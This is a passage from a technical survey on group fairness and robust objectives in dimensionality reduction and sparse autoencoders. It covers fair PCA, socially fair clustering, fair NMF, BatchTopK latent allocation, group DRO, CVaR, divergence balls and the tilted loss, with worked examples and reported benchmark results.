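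$$\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta')\;\le\;\sum_g q_g\big(L_g(\theta)-L_g^*\big)\;\le\;\max_g\,\text{regret}_g(\theta).$$

The first inequality holds because no shared model can have a lower loss on the mixture than the weighted average of the floors. In the example, the direction at $c=0.75$ is therefore at most 0.75 worse than the best single direction for the mixture, whatever the proportions of A and B.

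There are still reasons to use the raw error. A small regret for B doesn't help someone who needs B's error to be below 4.5. Regret subtracts the floor as if it were unavoidable, but the floor depends on the size of the model, and a second direction would remove B's error completely. Regret also depends on the scale of the data. If every vector in B doubled in length, B's error, floor and regret would all quadruple, giving B more influence on the solution, even though the share of variance lost would stay the same.

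### Fair PCA

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, introduced regret as a fairness criterion for PCA. A group's regret is its reconstruction error minus the lowest error it could have with the same number of directions. The researchers had found that PCA reconstructs women's faces less accurately than men's in the Labeled Faces in the Wild photographs. With 20 directions, the gap was up to 10% of the total error. It remained when they sampled men and women with equal probability, so unequal numbers of photographs did not explain it. Women's faces also had much higher regret than men's, so the gap was not only due to women's faces being harder to compress. PCA had chosen directions that suited men better.

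Let the rows of the matrices $A$ and $B$ be the examples in each group, let $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ be the best approximations of rank $d$ for each group alone, and let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be the approximations that a shared model gives. Fair PCA solves

$$\min_{\text{rank}(U)\le d}\;\max\left\{\frac{\|A-U_A\|_F^2-\|A-\hat A\|_F^2}{|A|},\;\frac{\|B-U_B\|_F^2-\|B-\hat B\|_F^2}{|B|}\right\},$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of examples and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries.

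Samadi and colleagues prove that two groups, A and B, have equal regret at any optimal subspace. Suppose A's regret were larger. It would still be larger after a small enough rotation of the subspace, so no such rotation could reduce A's error, or the subspace wouldn't be optimal. The subspace would therefore be a local minimum of A's error. Every local minimum of the PCA error is also a global minimum, so A's regret would be zero. But B's regret can't be negative, so A's couldn't be larger. The argument fails for raw errors, because a group's error can be as low as possible and still be the larger of the two.

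Samadi and colleagues relax the problem to solve it. A $d$-dimensional subspace corresponds to a projection matrix $P$ with $d$ eigenvalues equal to one and the rest equal to zero. Group $g$'s captured variance is $\mathrm{tr}(P\Sigma_g)$, so its regret is linear in $P$. But the set of candidate matrices isn't convex, because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix. The relaxation lets the eigenvalues take any value from zero to one, as long as they sum to at most $d$. This turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard solvers can handle.

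The relaxed solution may use fractions of directions. A second step holds the eigenvectors fixed and solves a linear program for the eigenvalues. With two groups, this program has a solution with at most two fractional eigenvalues, so the result uses at most $d+1$ directions. In the example above, the relaxed solution is $P=\mathrm{diag}(0.75,\,0.25)$. The reconstruction shrinks the first coordinate to 50% of its size and the second to 13%, which gives the same errors of 1.75 and 4.75.

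This is the "one extra dimension" of the paper's title. Using it is somewhat odd here, since a model that kept both coordinates at full size would have no error. The theorem guarantees only that $d+1$ directions match the lowest worst-group regret possible with $d$. A fair comparison would therefore give ordinary PCA the extra direction too.

For $m$ groups, the same method needs up to $m-1$ extra directions. Tantipongpipat, Samadi and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Criteria Dimensionality Reduction with Applications to Fairness*, reduced this to roughly the square root of the number of groups. Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis*, list the improved number as

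$$\left\lfloor\sqrt{2m+\tfrac14}-\tfrac32\right\rfloor.$$

Two groups need no extra direction, three to five groups need one, and 100 groups need 12 instead of 99. In the example, a single direction at 30 degrees to the first axis has $c=0.75$ and is already optimal. With more than two groups, the relaxation can have a better value than any actual subspace, and Tantipongpipat and colleagues show that the exact problem is NP-hard. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of groups and the number of directions are fixed.

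Equal regret is a consequence of minimax training with two groups, not its goal. With three or more groups, the regrets at the best solution may all differ except those tied for the highest. Kamani and colleagues define a subspace as fair if every group has the same regret, but this definition does not limit how high that regret can be. *A novel multi-objective-based approach to analyze trade-offs in Fair Principal Component Analysis* (Pelegrina, Brotto and colleagues, 2020) measures unfairness by the squared gap between two groups' raw errors. In the example, the squared gap is $(4c)^2$, which is smallest at $c=0$, so minimizing it raises A's error to 4 to match B's. Pelegrina and colleagues limit this danger by treating total error as a second objective and presenting a range of compromises between the two.

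### One component at a time

In ordinary PCA, the best ten directions include the best five, so a user can shorten the representation by dropping directions. Fair PCA lacks this property, because its best ten-dimensional subspace need not contain its best five-dimensional one.

*Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila, 2025) restores this property. Its method finds the single direction that minimizes the largest regret of any group, removes that direction from every group's data, and repeats. Each step can be solved exactly when there are two groups. With more groups the method is a heuristic, although its results in the paper's experiments were close to a theoretical bound on the best possible value.

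It is also usually much faster than a semidefinite program. For eight directions, it took 0.71 seconds instead of 143 on the COMPAS criminal-justice data and 1.28 seconds instead of 358 on a Catalan dataset on juvenile reoffending. It was slower on one of the ten datasets, where it took 0.23 seconds instead of 0.08.

The method redefines regret as a sum of shortfalls, one for each step. A group's shortfall at a step is the most variance that any one remaining direction could capture for that group, minus the variance that the chosen direction captures. In the two-dimensional example, the first component is the direction at $c=0.75$, which leaves each group with a shortfall of 0.75. The second component captures all the remaining variance, so the two together have no reconstruction error, but each group's total shortfall is still 0.75. The measure therefore penalizes capturing a group's variance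 late, which makes sense if users will shorten the representation but not if they will always keep all of it.

### A penalty on the worst regret

Users may still care about the average. *Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (Xu, Yang and Wood) adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the worst regret to the average error.

Under a condition on the eigenvalues, they prove that the solution is ordinary PCA with different group weights. If group $g$ has the share $p_g$ in the average, its new weight is

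$$w_g=\frac{p_g+\lambda\alpha_g}{1+\lambda}.$$

The $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one, and only groups tied for the worst regret can have a positive $\alpha_g$.

A small penalty may have no effect. In the example, B has the worst regret at $c=1$, so $\alpha_B=1$ and B's weight is $w_B=(0.1+\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$. The weighted covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,1+4w_B)$, so PCA keeps the first axis until $w_B$ reaches 75%, at $\lambda=2.6$. There the solution jumps from $c=1$ to $c=0.75$. The two eigenvalues are equal at that point, so the condition on them fails and the weights alone no longer determine a direction.

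In other cases the first improvements are almost free. A slight rotation away from the PCA solution, by an angle $\phi$, raises the average error only in proportion to $\phi^2$, because the average error is at its minimum there. The worst group is usually not at its own minimum, and its error can fall in proportion to $\phi$. For small $\lambda$, Xu and colleagues obtain

$$\text{fall in worst regret}\approx 2\zeta\lambda,\qquad \text{rise in average error}\approx\zeta\lambda^2.$$

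If one group alone has the worst regret, with covariance $\Sigma_w$, then

$$\zeta=\sum_{i\le k<j}\frac{(u_j^\top\Sigma_w u_i)^2}{\mu_i-\mu_j},$$

where $u_1,u_2,\ldots$ are the principal directions of the average covariance, $\mu_1,\mu_2,\ldots$ are their variances, and PCA keeps the first $k$. The numerator measures how strongly the kept and discarded directions are correlated within the worst group. In the example this correlation is zero, which is why small penalties did nothing.

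Real data usually have some such correlation. Xu and colleagues analysed the daily activity of 6,055 people in four age groups who wore wrist monitors for a US health survey, with 288 measurements per person. They kept two directions and repeated the analysis over 30 random splits into training and test data. At $\lambda=0.1$, the worst group's regret on the test data fell by a median of 18.5%, and the average error rose by 0.053%. Regret fell from 291 to 237 for 6- to 17-year-olds but rose for the other three groups, for instance from 85 to 108 for those aged 40 to 64. Quadrupling the penalty raised the median improvement only to 24.9%, while the increase in average error grew to 0.18%. Minimising the worst regret alone gave the largest improvement on the training data but not on the test data. A moderate penalty may therefore be safer than a pure worst-case objective when the groups are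 small.

### Clustering and matrix factorisation

K-means clustering stores $k$ centres and replaces each input with the nearest one. We can view the centres as a dictionary in which each input uses exactly one atom, with a coefficient of one. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2020) minimises the average loss of the worst-off group, using a modified version of Lloyd's algorithm, the standard method for k-means. Earlier work on fair clustering had mostly required each cluster to contain the groups in proportion, which doesn't ensure that the centres are close to any group's members.

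The socially fair objective uses raw cost, so it also has the problem of high floors. Suppose there is one centre, all of group A is at 0, and group B is split equally between 2 and 12. B's best centre is 7, where its cost is 25. The raw criterion puts the centre at about 5.3, where both groups have a cost of about 28. A regret criterion puts it at 3.5, where A's cost is 12.25 and B's is 37.25. Compared with the regret solution, the raw solution raises A's cost by about 16 and lowers B's by about 9.

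Most theoretical work on the raw objective studies how closely an algorithm can approach the optimum. *Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair Clustering* (2021) gives an approximation factor whose main term grows slowly with the number of groups $m$, in proportion to $\log m/\log\log m$. *Constant-Factor Approximation Algorithms for Socially Fair k-Clustering* (2022) avoids this growth by allowing up to $k+m$ centres, much as fair PCA allows extra directions. For k-means, it guarantees a loss at most about 98 times the optimum for $k$ centres, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. *Socially Fair Center-based and Linear Subspace Clustering* (2022) replaces the centres with subspaces, so each input uses one of several small sets of directions. This is closer to a sparse dictionary, but the objective is still raw loss per point.

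Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates each input as a sum of non-negative parts with non-negative coefficients. SAEs also use non-negative coefficients, but their atoms may have negative entries. *Towards a Fairer Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2024) takes each group's error, subtracts the error of a separate factorisation for that group, and divides the result by the norm of the group's data. This combines both corrections to the raw error. In the PCA example, dividing each regret by the group's variance would give $c=0.84$, between the solutions for average loss and plain regret.

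The floor, meaning the lowest error achievable for a group on its own, is uncertain here because finding the best NMF for even a single group is NP-hard. In practice, the floor is whatever error an algorithm happened to reach. In the minimax solution, a group whose error is below the maximum can also have slightly worse coefficients without changing the objective, so the method is designed to reduce the other groups' errors too.

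### Estimating the floor of a sparse autoencoder

SAEs have the same difficulty as NMF, but addressing it takes more compute. Estimating a group's floor requires training a separate SAE on that group alone, with the same number of latents and the same L0. With 20 groups, this means 20 training runs before the shared one. The fair PCA methods also need each group's own optimum, as Kamani and colleagues note, but in PCA this takes only one matrix decomposition per group.

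Poor training makes a group's estimated floor too high, so its regret looks too small and the shared dictionary fits that group less well than it should. In the PCA example, suppose a bad fit put A's floor at 1.4 instead of 1. The estimated regrets would be $2.6-3c$ and $c$, and the solution would move to $c=0.65$. A's true regret would then be 1.05 instead of 0.75. In general, if every estimated floor is within $\epsilon$ of the true one, the chosen model's worst regret is at most $2\epsilon$ above the best possible.

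A shortage of data causes the opposite error. Suppose a rare subdomain has 10,000 training examples and the dictionary has 16,384 latents. A TopK SAE can then store each example as an atom and reconstruct it perfectly with one active latent. The floor estimated on the training data is zero, so subtracting it leaves the raw error unchanged. PCA has a milder form of this bias because the best directions for a sample also fit its noise. This makes the estimated floor too low on average and the regret too high, especially for small groups.

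Measuring error on held-out data exposes the memorisation, but the regret can then be negative. An SAE trained on 10,000 examples may reconstruct new text from the subdomain worse than the shared SAE, which has learned general atoms from the rest of the data. Any dictionary of the permitted size and L0 gives an upper bound on the floor, so the lowest held-out error among several candidates is a more reliable estimate of it. One candidate could be the shared SAE after further training on the subdomain.

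The share of variance lost takes much less compute to measure, since it requires no additional SAE, but it does require a choice of mean. Suppose a topic's activations differ from the overall mean by a fixed vector with squared length 8 and vary around their own mean with variance 2. An SAE that reproduces only the fixed vector can identify the topic but can't distinguish anything within it. Its error is 2, which is 20% of the variance around the overall mean but 100% of the variance around the topic's own mean. Among the PCA studies, Samadi and colleagues centred all the data together, whereas Matakos and colleagues and Xu and colleagues centred each group separately.

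Neither correction makes squared error a measure of importance. *BehaviorBox* (2025), for example, uses SAEs to find kinds of text on which two language models differ. Its inputs combine a long text embedding with two probabilities. The embedding's many coordinates could dominate the loss, so the method scales up the probabilities until they make up 70% of the input's magnitude. The features that distinguish a rare topic may likewise be small parts of its activation vectors, and the SAE could then miss them and still have a low error for that group.

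### When the loss includes a sparsity penalty

The original SAE loss adds an L1 penalty to the squared error. Let $E_g$ be group $g$'s mean squared error and $S_g$ the mean sum of its latents' activations. If the group loss is $E_g+\lambda S_g$, the group with the highest loss may be the one with the most activation rather than the worst reconstruction. With $\lambda=0.1$, a group with $E=1.0$ and $S=5$ has a loss of 1.5, and a group with $E=0.8$ and $S=9$ has a loss of 1.7. Training would then prioritise the second group, and could lower its loss to 1.55 by reducing $S$ to 6 while $E$ rose to 0.95, making that group's reconstruction worse.

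The obvious alternative is to apply the worst-case weights $q_g$ to the error only and keep the ordinary average for the penalty. But this changes the price of an active latent from group to group:

$$\sum_g q_gE_g+\lambda\sum_g p_gS_g=\sum_g q_g\Big(E_g+\lambda\,\frac{p_g}{q_g}\,S_g\Big).$$

If a group supplies 1% of the data and receives a weight of 50%, its effective penalty is $\lambda/50$. The group's examples can then activate many more latents, and their error will probably fall even if the dictionary contains no better atoms for them. Lower worst-group error therefore means little unless each group's L0 is also reported.

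A TopK SAE avoids both problems because it needs no L1 penalty and gives every input the same number of active latents. The disadvantage is that simple inputs receive as many latents as complicated ones.

### Groups that share a budget of active latents

BatchTopK was designed to remove that disadvantage. It keeps $nk$ activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so only the average number per input is fixed at $k$. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), it had lower reconstruction error than TopK at every value of $k$ tested on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B. It is still used, for example for every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

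Groups compete for this budget. Suppose, for example, that a batch has one input from a common group and one from a rare group, and that $k=2$. Before selection, the latents' activations are 9, 7, 6 and 5 on the common input and 4, 3 and 1 on the rare one. If the atoms are perpendicular and have length one, dropping an activation $a$ adds $a^2$ to the error.

| Selection | Latents kept (common, rare) | Errors | Share lost | Average error |
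|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2, 2 | 61, 1 | 32%, 4% | 31 |
| BatchTopK | 4, 0 | 0, 26 | 0%, 100% | 13 |

BatchTopK more than halves the average error and lowers the worst raw error from 61 to 26, but it loses the rare input completely. Comparing the groups by raw error would suggest that BatchTopK had helped the worst-off group, while the share lost shows the opposite. Regret leads to the same conclusion as the share lost, provided that the floors come from SAEs that allow two latents per input. The rare input's floor is then 1, so its regret under BatchTopK is 25.

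If the atoms are orthogonal, keeping the $nk$ largest activations minimises the total error of the batch. BatchTopK therefore allocates active latents by average loss, even if the atoms are trained with group weights. Minimising a weighted error would require ranking latents by $w_ga^2$, where $a$ is the latent's activation and $w_g$ is the weight of the input's group.

This competition depends on the size of the activations, not on how common the group is, so a rare topic with unusually strong activations would take latents from common text. Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) address this case in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*. They call it an "activation lottery", in which rare but strong latents crowd out weaker ones that carry more information. Their method scores each latent over the whole batch, then selects activations only from the highest-scoring latents. In its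 strictest setting, only $k$ latents are available to the entire batch. That seems likely to harm rare subdomains if the score is the latent's total strength, since a latent that fires on a few tokens will usually have a low total.

After training, BatchTopK replaces the selection with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over several batches. This ends the competition, since each input's code no longer depends on the rest of its batch, but the effects may persist. A group with weak activations will still have fewer of them above the threshold. The threshold also depends on the mixture of groups in the batches used to set it, so an SAE trained on batches with extra rare text may have a different L0 on ordinary text.

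One remedy is to run the selection separately within each group, keeping $n_gk$ activations for the $n_g$ inputs from group $g$. Every group then averages $k$ active latents per input during training, and complicated inputs can still use more latents than simpler ones in the same group. This requires a group label for every training example and enough examples from each group in every batch.

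## Choosing the groups, or working without group labels

Regret and raw error are both compared across a predefined list of groups. Which groups training protects depends on this list, because the uncertainty set of group DRO contains only mixtures of the listed groups. An unlisted topic counts only as part of a larger group. Methods that need no group labels define the uncertainty set differently, for instance to include every sufficiently large part of the data, and so protect different examples.

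### Coarse and fine labels

Suppose crystallography makes up 5% of the text labelled "chemistry". An SAE has an error of 1.0 on crystallography and 0.2 on the other chemistry text, so its error on the whole group is 0.24. If legal text has an error of 0.30, group DRO puts its weight on legal text, although the error on crystallography is much higher. If losses can't be negative, a group loss of $L_g$ implies only that a subgroup making up a fraction $s$ of the group has a loss of at most $L_g/s$. For crystallography that bound is 4.8, which is too loose to be useful.

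*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem, known as hidden stratification, in image classifiers. One model that separated benign from malignant skin lesions had an overall AUROC of 0.957. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. But 48% of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch that made them very easy to classify. The score fell to 0.922 when the benign images were limited to those without a patch, and to 0.875 when they were limited to those that had needed a biopsy.

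Finer labels helped identify the problem, but training with them did not solve it. When Sohoni and colleagues ran group DRO with the true patch labels, the two scores were 0.923 and 0.875, almost the same as before. The training loss on images without a patch also barely fell. They suspect that these images are inherently harder, which would mean that the group has a high floor, as described in the previous section.

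Splitting a group never lowers the worst-group loss, because the group's loss is an average of the losses of its parts. Finer groups therefore give a stronger guarantee on the training data. But each group's loss is then estimated from fewer examples, and taking the maximum favors groups whose estimates are too high by chance. If 100,000 examples whose losses have a standard deviation of 1 are divided into 10 equal-sized groups with the same true loss, the highest group mean will typically be about 0.015 above that loss. With 1,000 groups of 100 examples, it will be about 0.32 above, and group DRO will give extra weight to a group whose sampled losses just happened to be high.

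Sohoni and colleagues showed both effects in an experiment on handwritten digits. They removed 95% of the eights and trained a model to tell digits below five from the rest. They then formed groups by clustering the examples in each class, without using the digit labels.

| Clusters per class | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |

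Training with 100 clusters per class did worse than average-loss training, which uses no groups and reached 93.9%. Small samples may be only part of the reason, because very small clusters also correspond less well to real digits.

Sagawa and colleagues partly compensate for small samples by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. With $C=2$, a group of 56 images gets an extra 0.27 and a group of 3,500 gets 0.03. This gives priority to the groups whose training loss predicts their test loss least reliably, but it doesn't replace the missing examples.

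If we kept splitting the groups, every example would become its own group, and training would minimise the single largest loss in the dataset. One corrupted document could then determine the whole dictionary. The label-free objectives below all fall between this extreme and minimising the mean loss.

### The worst fraction of examples

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$ out of $n$, and give each example a relative weight $r_i\ge 0$, with the weights averaging one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the largest weighted loss possible when no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$:

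$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_{r}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell_i=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\eta)_+\right\},$$

where $(a)_+$ is $a$ if $a$ is positive and zero otherwise. The maximum puts weight $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples and nothing on the others, so CVaR is the mean loss over that fraction.

The second expression follows because, for any threshold $\eta$, the weighted loss equals $\eta$ plus the weighted average of $\ell_i-\eta$. That average is largest when every example above the threshold has weight $1/\alpha$ and every example below it has weight zero. The two expressions are equal when $\eta$ is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. One can therefore minimise over the model and $\eta$ together without sorting the whole dataset.

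CVaR also bounds the mean loss of every part of the data whose share $a$ is at least $\alpha$. Restricting attention to such a part is the same as giving its examples weight $1/a$ and all others zero. CVaR's maximum includes this weighting because $a\ge\alpha$, so the part's mean loss is at most $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. This holds even for parts that nobody knows exist. CVaR and group DRO differ only in the distributions they allow, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (Chen, Shi and Soh, 2026) recovers both as special cases of a single formulation.

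If 99 of 100 examples have a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 3, the mean loss is 1.02. The worst 10% consists of the hard example and nine of the others, so CVaR is $(3+9)/10=1.2$. The hard example has 1% of the weight in the mean and 10% in CVaR.

### Divergence balls

CVaR caps each weight separately. Another approach limits how far the weights may move from equality overall. It measures the distance by a divergence

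$$D_f=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i),$$

and allows every weighting with $D_f\le\rho$. The choice $f(r)=(r-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, and $f(r)=r\log r$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The allowed distributions form a ball around the training data with radius $\rho$.

For the chi-squared ball, the worst case is usually just the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

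$$\max_{D_f\le\rho}\;\frac1n\sum_i r_i\ell_i=\text{mean}(\ell)+\sqrt{\rho}\;\text{sd}(\ell).$$

This holds if the radius is small enough that no weight would have to be negative. Training on this objective therefore penalises variation in the losses as well as their average.

The radius is easier to interpret in terms of the parts of the data it covers. Putting all the weight on a part with share $a$ gives a chi-squared divergence of $1/a-1$ and a KL divergence of $\log(1/a)$. To cover every part with a share of at least 10%, the chi-squared ball needs a radius of 9 and the KL ball a radius of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. CVaR at 10% gives the same guarantee, but the balls also include more extreme weightings. In the 100-example case, the chi-squared ball allows up to 31% of the weight on the hard example, for a worst-case loss of 1.62, and the KL ball allows up to 64%, for a worst-case loss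 of 2.28. The worst-case loss for CVaR is 1.2.

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, object that divergence balls make training guard against implausible distributions. The example supports their objection, because a user who wants to protect groups of 10% or more gains nothing from a ball that lets one example in 100 count for 64%.

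### The tilted loss

The tilted loss replaces the mean with a log-mean-exponential average. For a tilt parameter $t>0$,

$$L_t=\frac1t\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\ell_i}\right).$$

$L_t$ approaches the mean loss as $t$ approaches zero and the largest loss as $t$ grows. For small $t$, $L_t$ is roughly the mean plus $t/2$ times the variance.

The formula looks arbitrary, but it is the solution to a reweighting problem much like those above. Let $q_i$ be the weights, now scaled to sum to one, and let $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)=\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)$ be their divergence from equal weights $u$. Instead of forbidding distant weightings, we charge for them at a price of $1/t$ per unit of divergence. The claim is that

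$$L_t=\max_{q}\left\{\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,u)\right\}.$$

To prove it, define the candidate weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{t\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\ell_j}}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $\ell_i=L_t+\frac1t\log(nw_i)$. Substituting this for $\ell_i$ in the expression inside the braces gives

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i-\frac1t\sum_i q_i\log(nq_i)=L_t-\frac1t\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{w_i}=L_t-\frac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,w).$$

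A KL divergence is never negative and is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is $L_t$, attained at $q=w$. The gradient of $L_t$ is $\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i$, so the worst-case weights are the same weights that the examples receive in training.

The table compares the objectives on the same 100 examples.

| Objective | Value | Weight on the hard example |
|---|---|---|
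| Mean | 1.02 | 1% |
| Tilted loss, $t=1$ | 1.06 | 7% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1.20 | 10% |
| Chi-squared ball, radius 9 | 1.62 | 31% |
| Tilted loss, $t=5$ | 2.08 | 99.6% |
| KL ball, radius $\log 10$ | 2.28 | 64% |

At $t=5$, a single example supplies almost the whole gradient. This is not apparent from the objective's value of 2.08, which is the weighted loss of 2.99 minus a KL penalty of 0.91. A user who looked only at that value might think the objective was a compromise between the mean and the maximum.

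The effect of $t$ also depends on the scale of the losses. If training halved every loss in the example, to 0.5 and 1.5, the hard example's weight at $t=5$ would fall from 99.6% to 60%. So a fixed tilt weakens as the model improves, and a value that suits one SAE may not suit another trained on larger activations. A KL ball avoids this because its worst-case loss is the minimum of $L_t+\rho/t$ over all $t$, so in effect the tilt adjusts whenever the losses change.

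Nothing restricts the tilted loss to single examples. With group labels one can tilt the group losses instead:

$$\frac1t\log\sum_g p_g\,e^{tL_g}.$$

Suppose the 100 examples form two groups of 50. The group with the hard example has an average loss of 1.04, and the other has an average loss of 1. At $t=5$ the group with the hard example gets 55% of the weight. That weight is split evenly among its 50 examples, so the hard example gets 1.1%, compared with 99.6% when each example is weighted separately.

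### Hard examples and rare groups

The high-loss examples that CVaR, divergence balls and the per-example tilted loss put more weight on need not come from a rare group. Suppose a rare group makes up 1% of the data and each of its examples has a loss of 2. In the common group, a tenth of the examples have a loss of 4 and the rest have a loss of two thirds, so the group's mean loss is 1. The rare group's mean loss is twice as high, so group DRO would give it all the weight. CVaR at 1% gives it none, even though $\alpha$ matches the rare group's share of the data, because common-group examples with a loss of 4 fill the whole tail. The tilted loss at $t=5$ gives the rare group less than 0.001% of the weight, compared with 1% under average-loss training.

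CVaR's guarantee still holds here, because the rare group's loss of 2 is below the CVaR of 4. But the bound is loose, and lowering it further wouldn't necessarily help the rare group.

Random noise can cause the same problem. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, fit a line through the origin to data in which 15% of the points lie to the left of zero and have no noise, while 85% lie to the right and are very noisy. The line with the lowest average loss has a mean absolute error of 1.0 on the left and 0.80 on the right. The error on the right is entirely noise, which no line could remove. But the points with the largest individual errors are mostly on the right, so an objective based on the worst single examples puts most of its weight there and little on the minority.

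How much this matters varies between datasets. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, compare CVaR with other methods on Waterbirds, the bird photographs described earlier, and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which the model must recognise blond hair and the smallest group is blond men. CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from 63.2% to 75.9% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 64.4% on CelebA. Group DRO with group labels for all the training data reached 90.7% on Waterbirds and 88.7% on CelebA. On CelebA, CVaR also reduced average accuracy from 95.6% to 82.5%, whereas group DRO reduced it only to 92.8%.

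On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, per-example worst-case training produced higher error on the worse-off groups than training on average loss. Duchi and colleagues split the test set into two groups in seven different ways, for instance into Black and non-Black defendants, and recorded the error rate of whichever group did worse in each split. CVaR raised this error by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points, and a chi-squared version raised it by 4.0 to 10.9 points.

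Outliers probably cause some of these failures, since removing them stabilised DRO on COMPAS in the *DORO* experiments. One could build this into training by discarding the small fraction of examples with the highest losses before computing CVaR. In the 100-example case, discarding the top 1% leaves only losses of 1. But if the discarded example was the only one from a rare topic, that topic no longer contributes to training at all. A garbled document and a legitimate document on an unfamiliar subject can have the same loss, so telling them apart requires further information about the examples.

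### Subpopulations defined by covariates

Duchi and colleagues use the input variables, or covariates, as that further information. They average the loss over everything random apart from the covariates $x$ and take the CVaR of the result:

$$\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

The worst case is now chosen from parts of the data defined by $x$. In the line-fitting example, the noise on the right averages out, so the worst case falls on the left, where the line really fits badly.

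Usually each $x$ appears only once, so its expected loss can't be estimated by averaging. Duchi and colleagues therefore assume that the expected loss changes smoothly with $x$, which lets the method combine losses from nearby examples. A variable $B_{ij}$ records how much loss the method transfers from example $i$ to example $j$, with a penalty that increases with the distance between them. These transfers smooth away an isolated high loss next to many low ones but preserve a cluster of high losses. A smoothness constant controls how much loss is transferred, and its two extremes give average-loss training and the per-example worst case.

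On COMPAS, this method lowered the worse half's error by 1.1 to 2.6 points in six of the seven divisions, at one setting of the smoothness constant. In the seventh, the error rose by 0.4 points, well within the uncertainty. On a word-similarity task, average-loss training had large errors on about 5% of the test pairs, where its predictions were close to random. Training for the per-example worst case cut these errors by nearly half, and the covariate version cut them further. It also did best when Duchi and colleagues trained a model on red wines and tested it on white ones, a shift its guarantee doesn't cover.

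This method is hard to apply to sparse dictionaries for two reasons. First, the matrix $B$ has an entry for every pair of examples, so a million documents would need a trillion entries. Second, in reconstruction the input is its own target. Given the full activation vector, there is no noise to average out, and the method reduces to the ordinary CVaR. Duchi and colleagues point out that one can define the subpopulations by only some variables, such as geographic location. For an SAE, one might use a summary of the document and average the loss over the document's tokens. A few odd tokens would then matter less than a whole family of documents that the SAE reconstructs badly.

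### Groups found by clustering

Sohoni and colleagues instead infer the missing labels and then run group DRO. Their method, GEORGE, trains a classifier on the average loss and clusters the activations of its second-to-last layer separately within each class. It then trains a new classifier with the clusters as groups. Standard clustering methods tended to overlook small clusters, so GEORGE splits each cluster into five and keeps any piece that is large enough and is better separated from its neighbours than before. The full procedure takes two to three times as long as ordinary training.

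GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, where group DRO with the true group labels reached 89.3%. Sohoni and colleagues report gains of up to 22 percentage points in their abstract, but the largest gain comes from Waterbirds when the validation set contained a higher share of the rare groups than the training set did. They used the validation set to decide which version of the model to keep. When the shares matched, the gain was 13 points. A practitioner who doesn't know the rare groups can't usually count on having a validation set with a higher share of them.

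Poor clusters explain much of the shortfall on CelebA. The best-matching cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of it. Sohoni and colleagues then clustered embeddings from a large pretrained image model instead. Blond men made up 93% of the best cluster, and GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%, nearly as high as with true labels. On the other datasets the pretrained embeddings gave worse results, and in the digits experiment the rare eights never formed a cluster of their own. Selecting by GEORGE's automatic clustering score would also have ruled out these embeddings on CelebA, so it is hard to know which representation to cluster without group labels.

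In some cases GEORGE is closer to a per-example method than it appears. For Waterbirds and the original CelebA runs, it clustered images by a single number, which measures how far each image lies towards the wrong side of the first model's decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to picking out images the first model got wrong or nearly wrong. It works on these benchmarks because the first model misclassifies the rare groups far more often than the common ones.

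Seo and colleagues also cluster the features of an average-loss model, but they replace the worst-case objective with milder weights. Each example's weight is its cluster's mean loss divided by the number of examples in the cluster. A cluster's total weight is therefore proportional to its mean loss, regardless of its size. A cluster with twice the loss of another gets twice the weight, whereas the worst-case objective would give it all the weight. They tested this on 22 CelebA attributes, with gender as the attribute that misleads the model. Average worst-group accuracy rose from 39.9% to 69.8%, nearly the same as the 69.7% for group DRO with true group labels. The two methods differed more on some individual attributes. The clustering method reached 82.5% on blond hair, compared with 87.9% for group DRO, and 39.8% on heavy makeup, compared with 21.4%.

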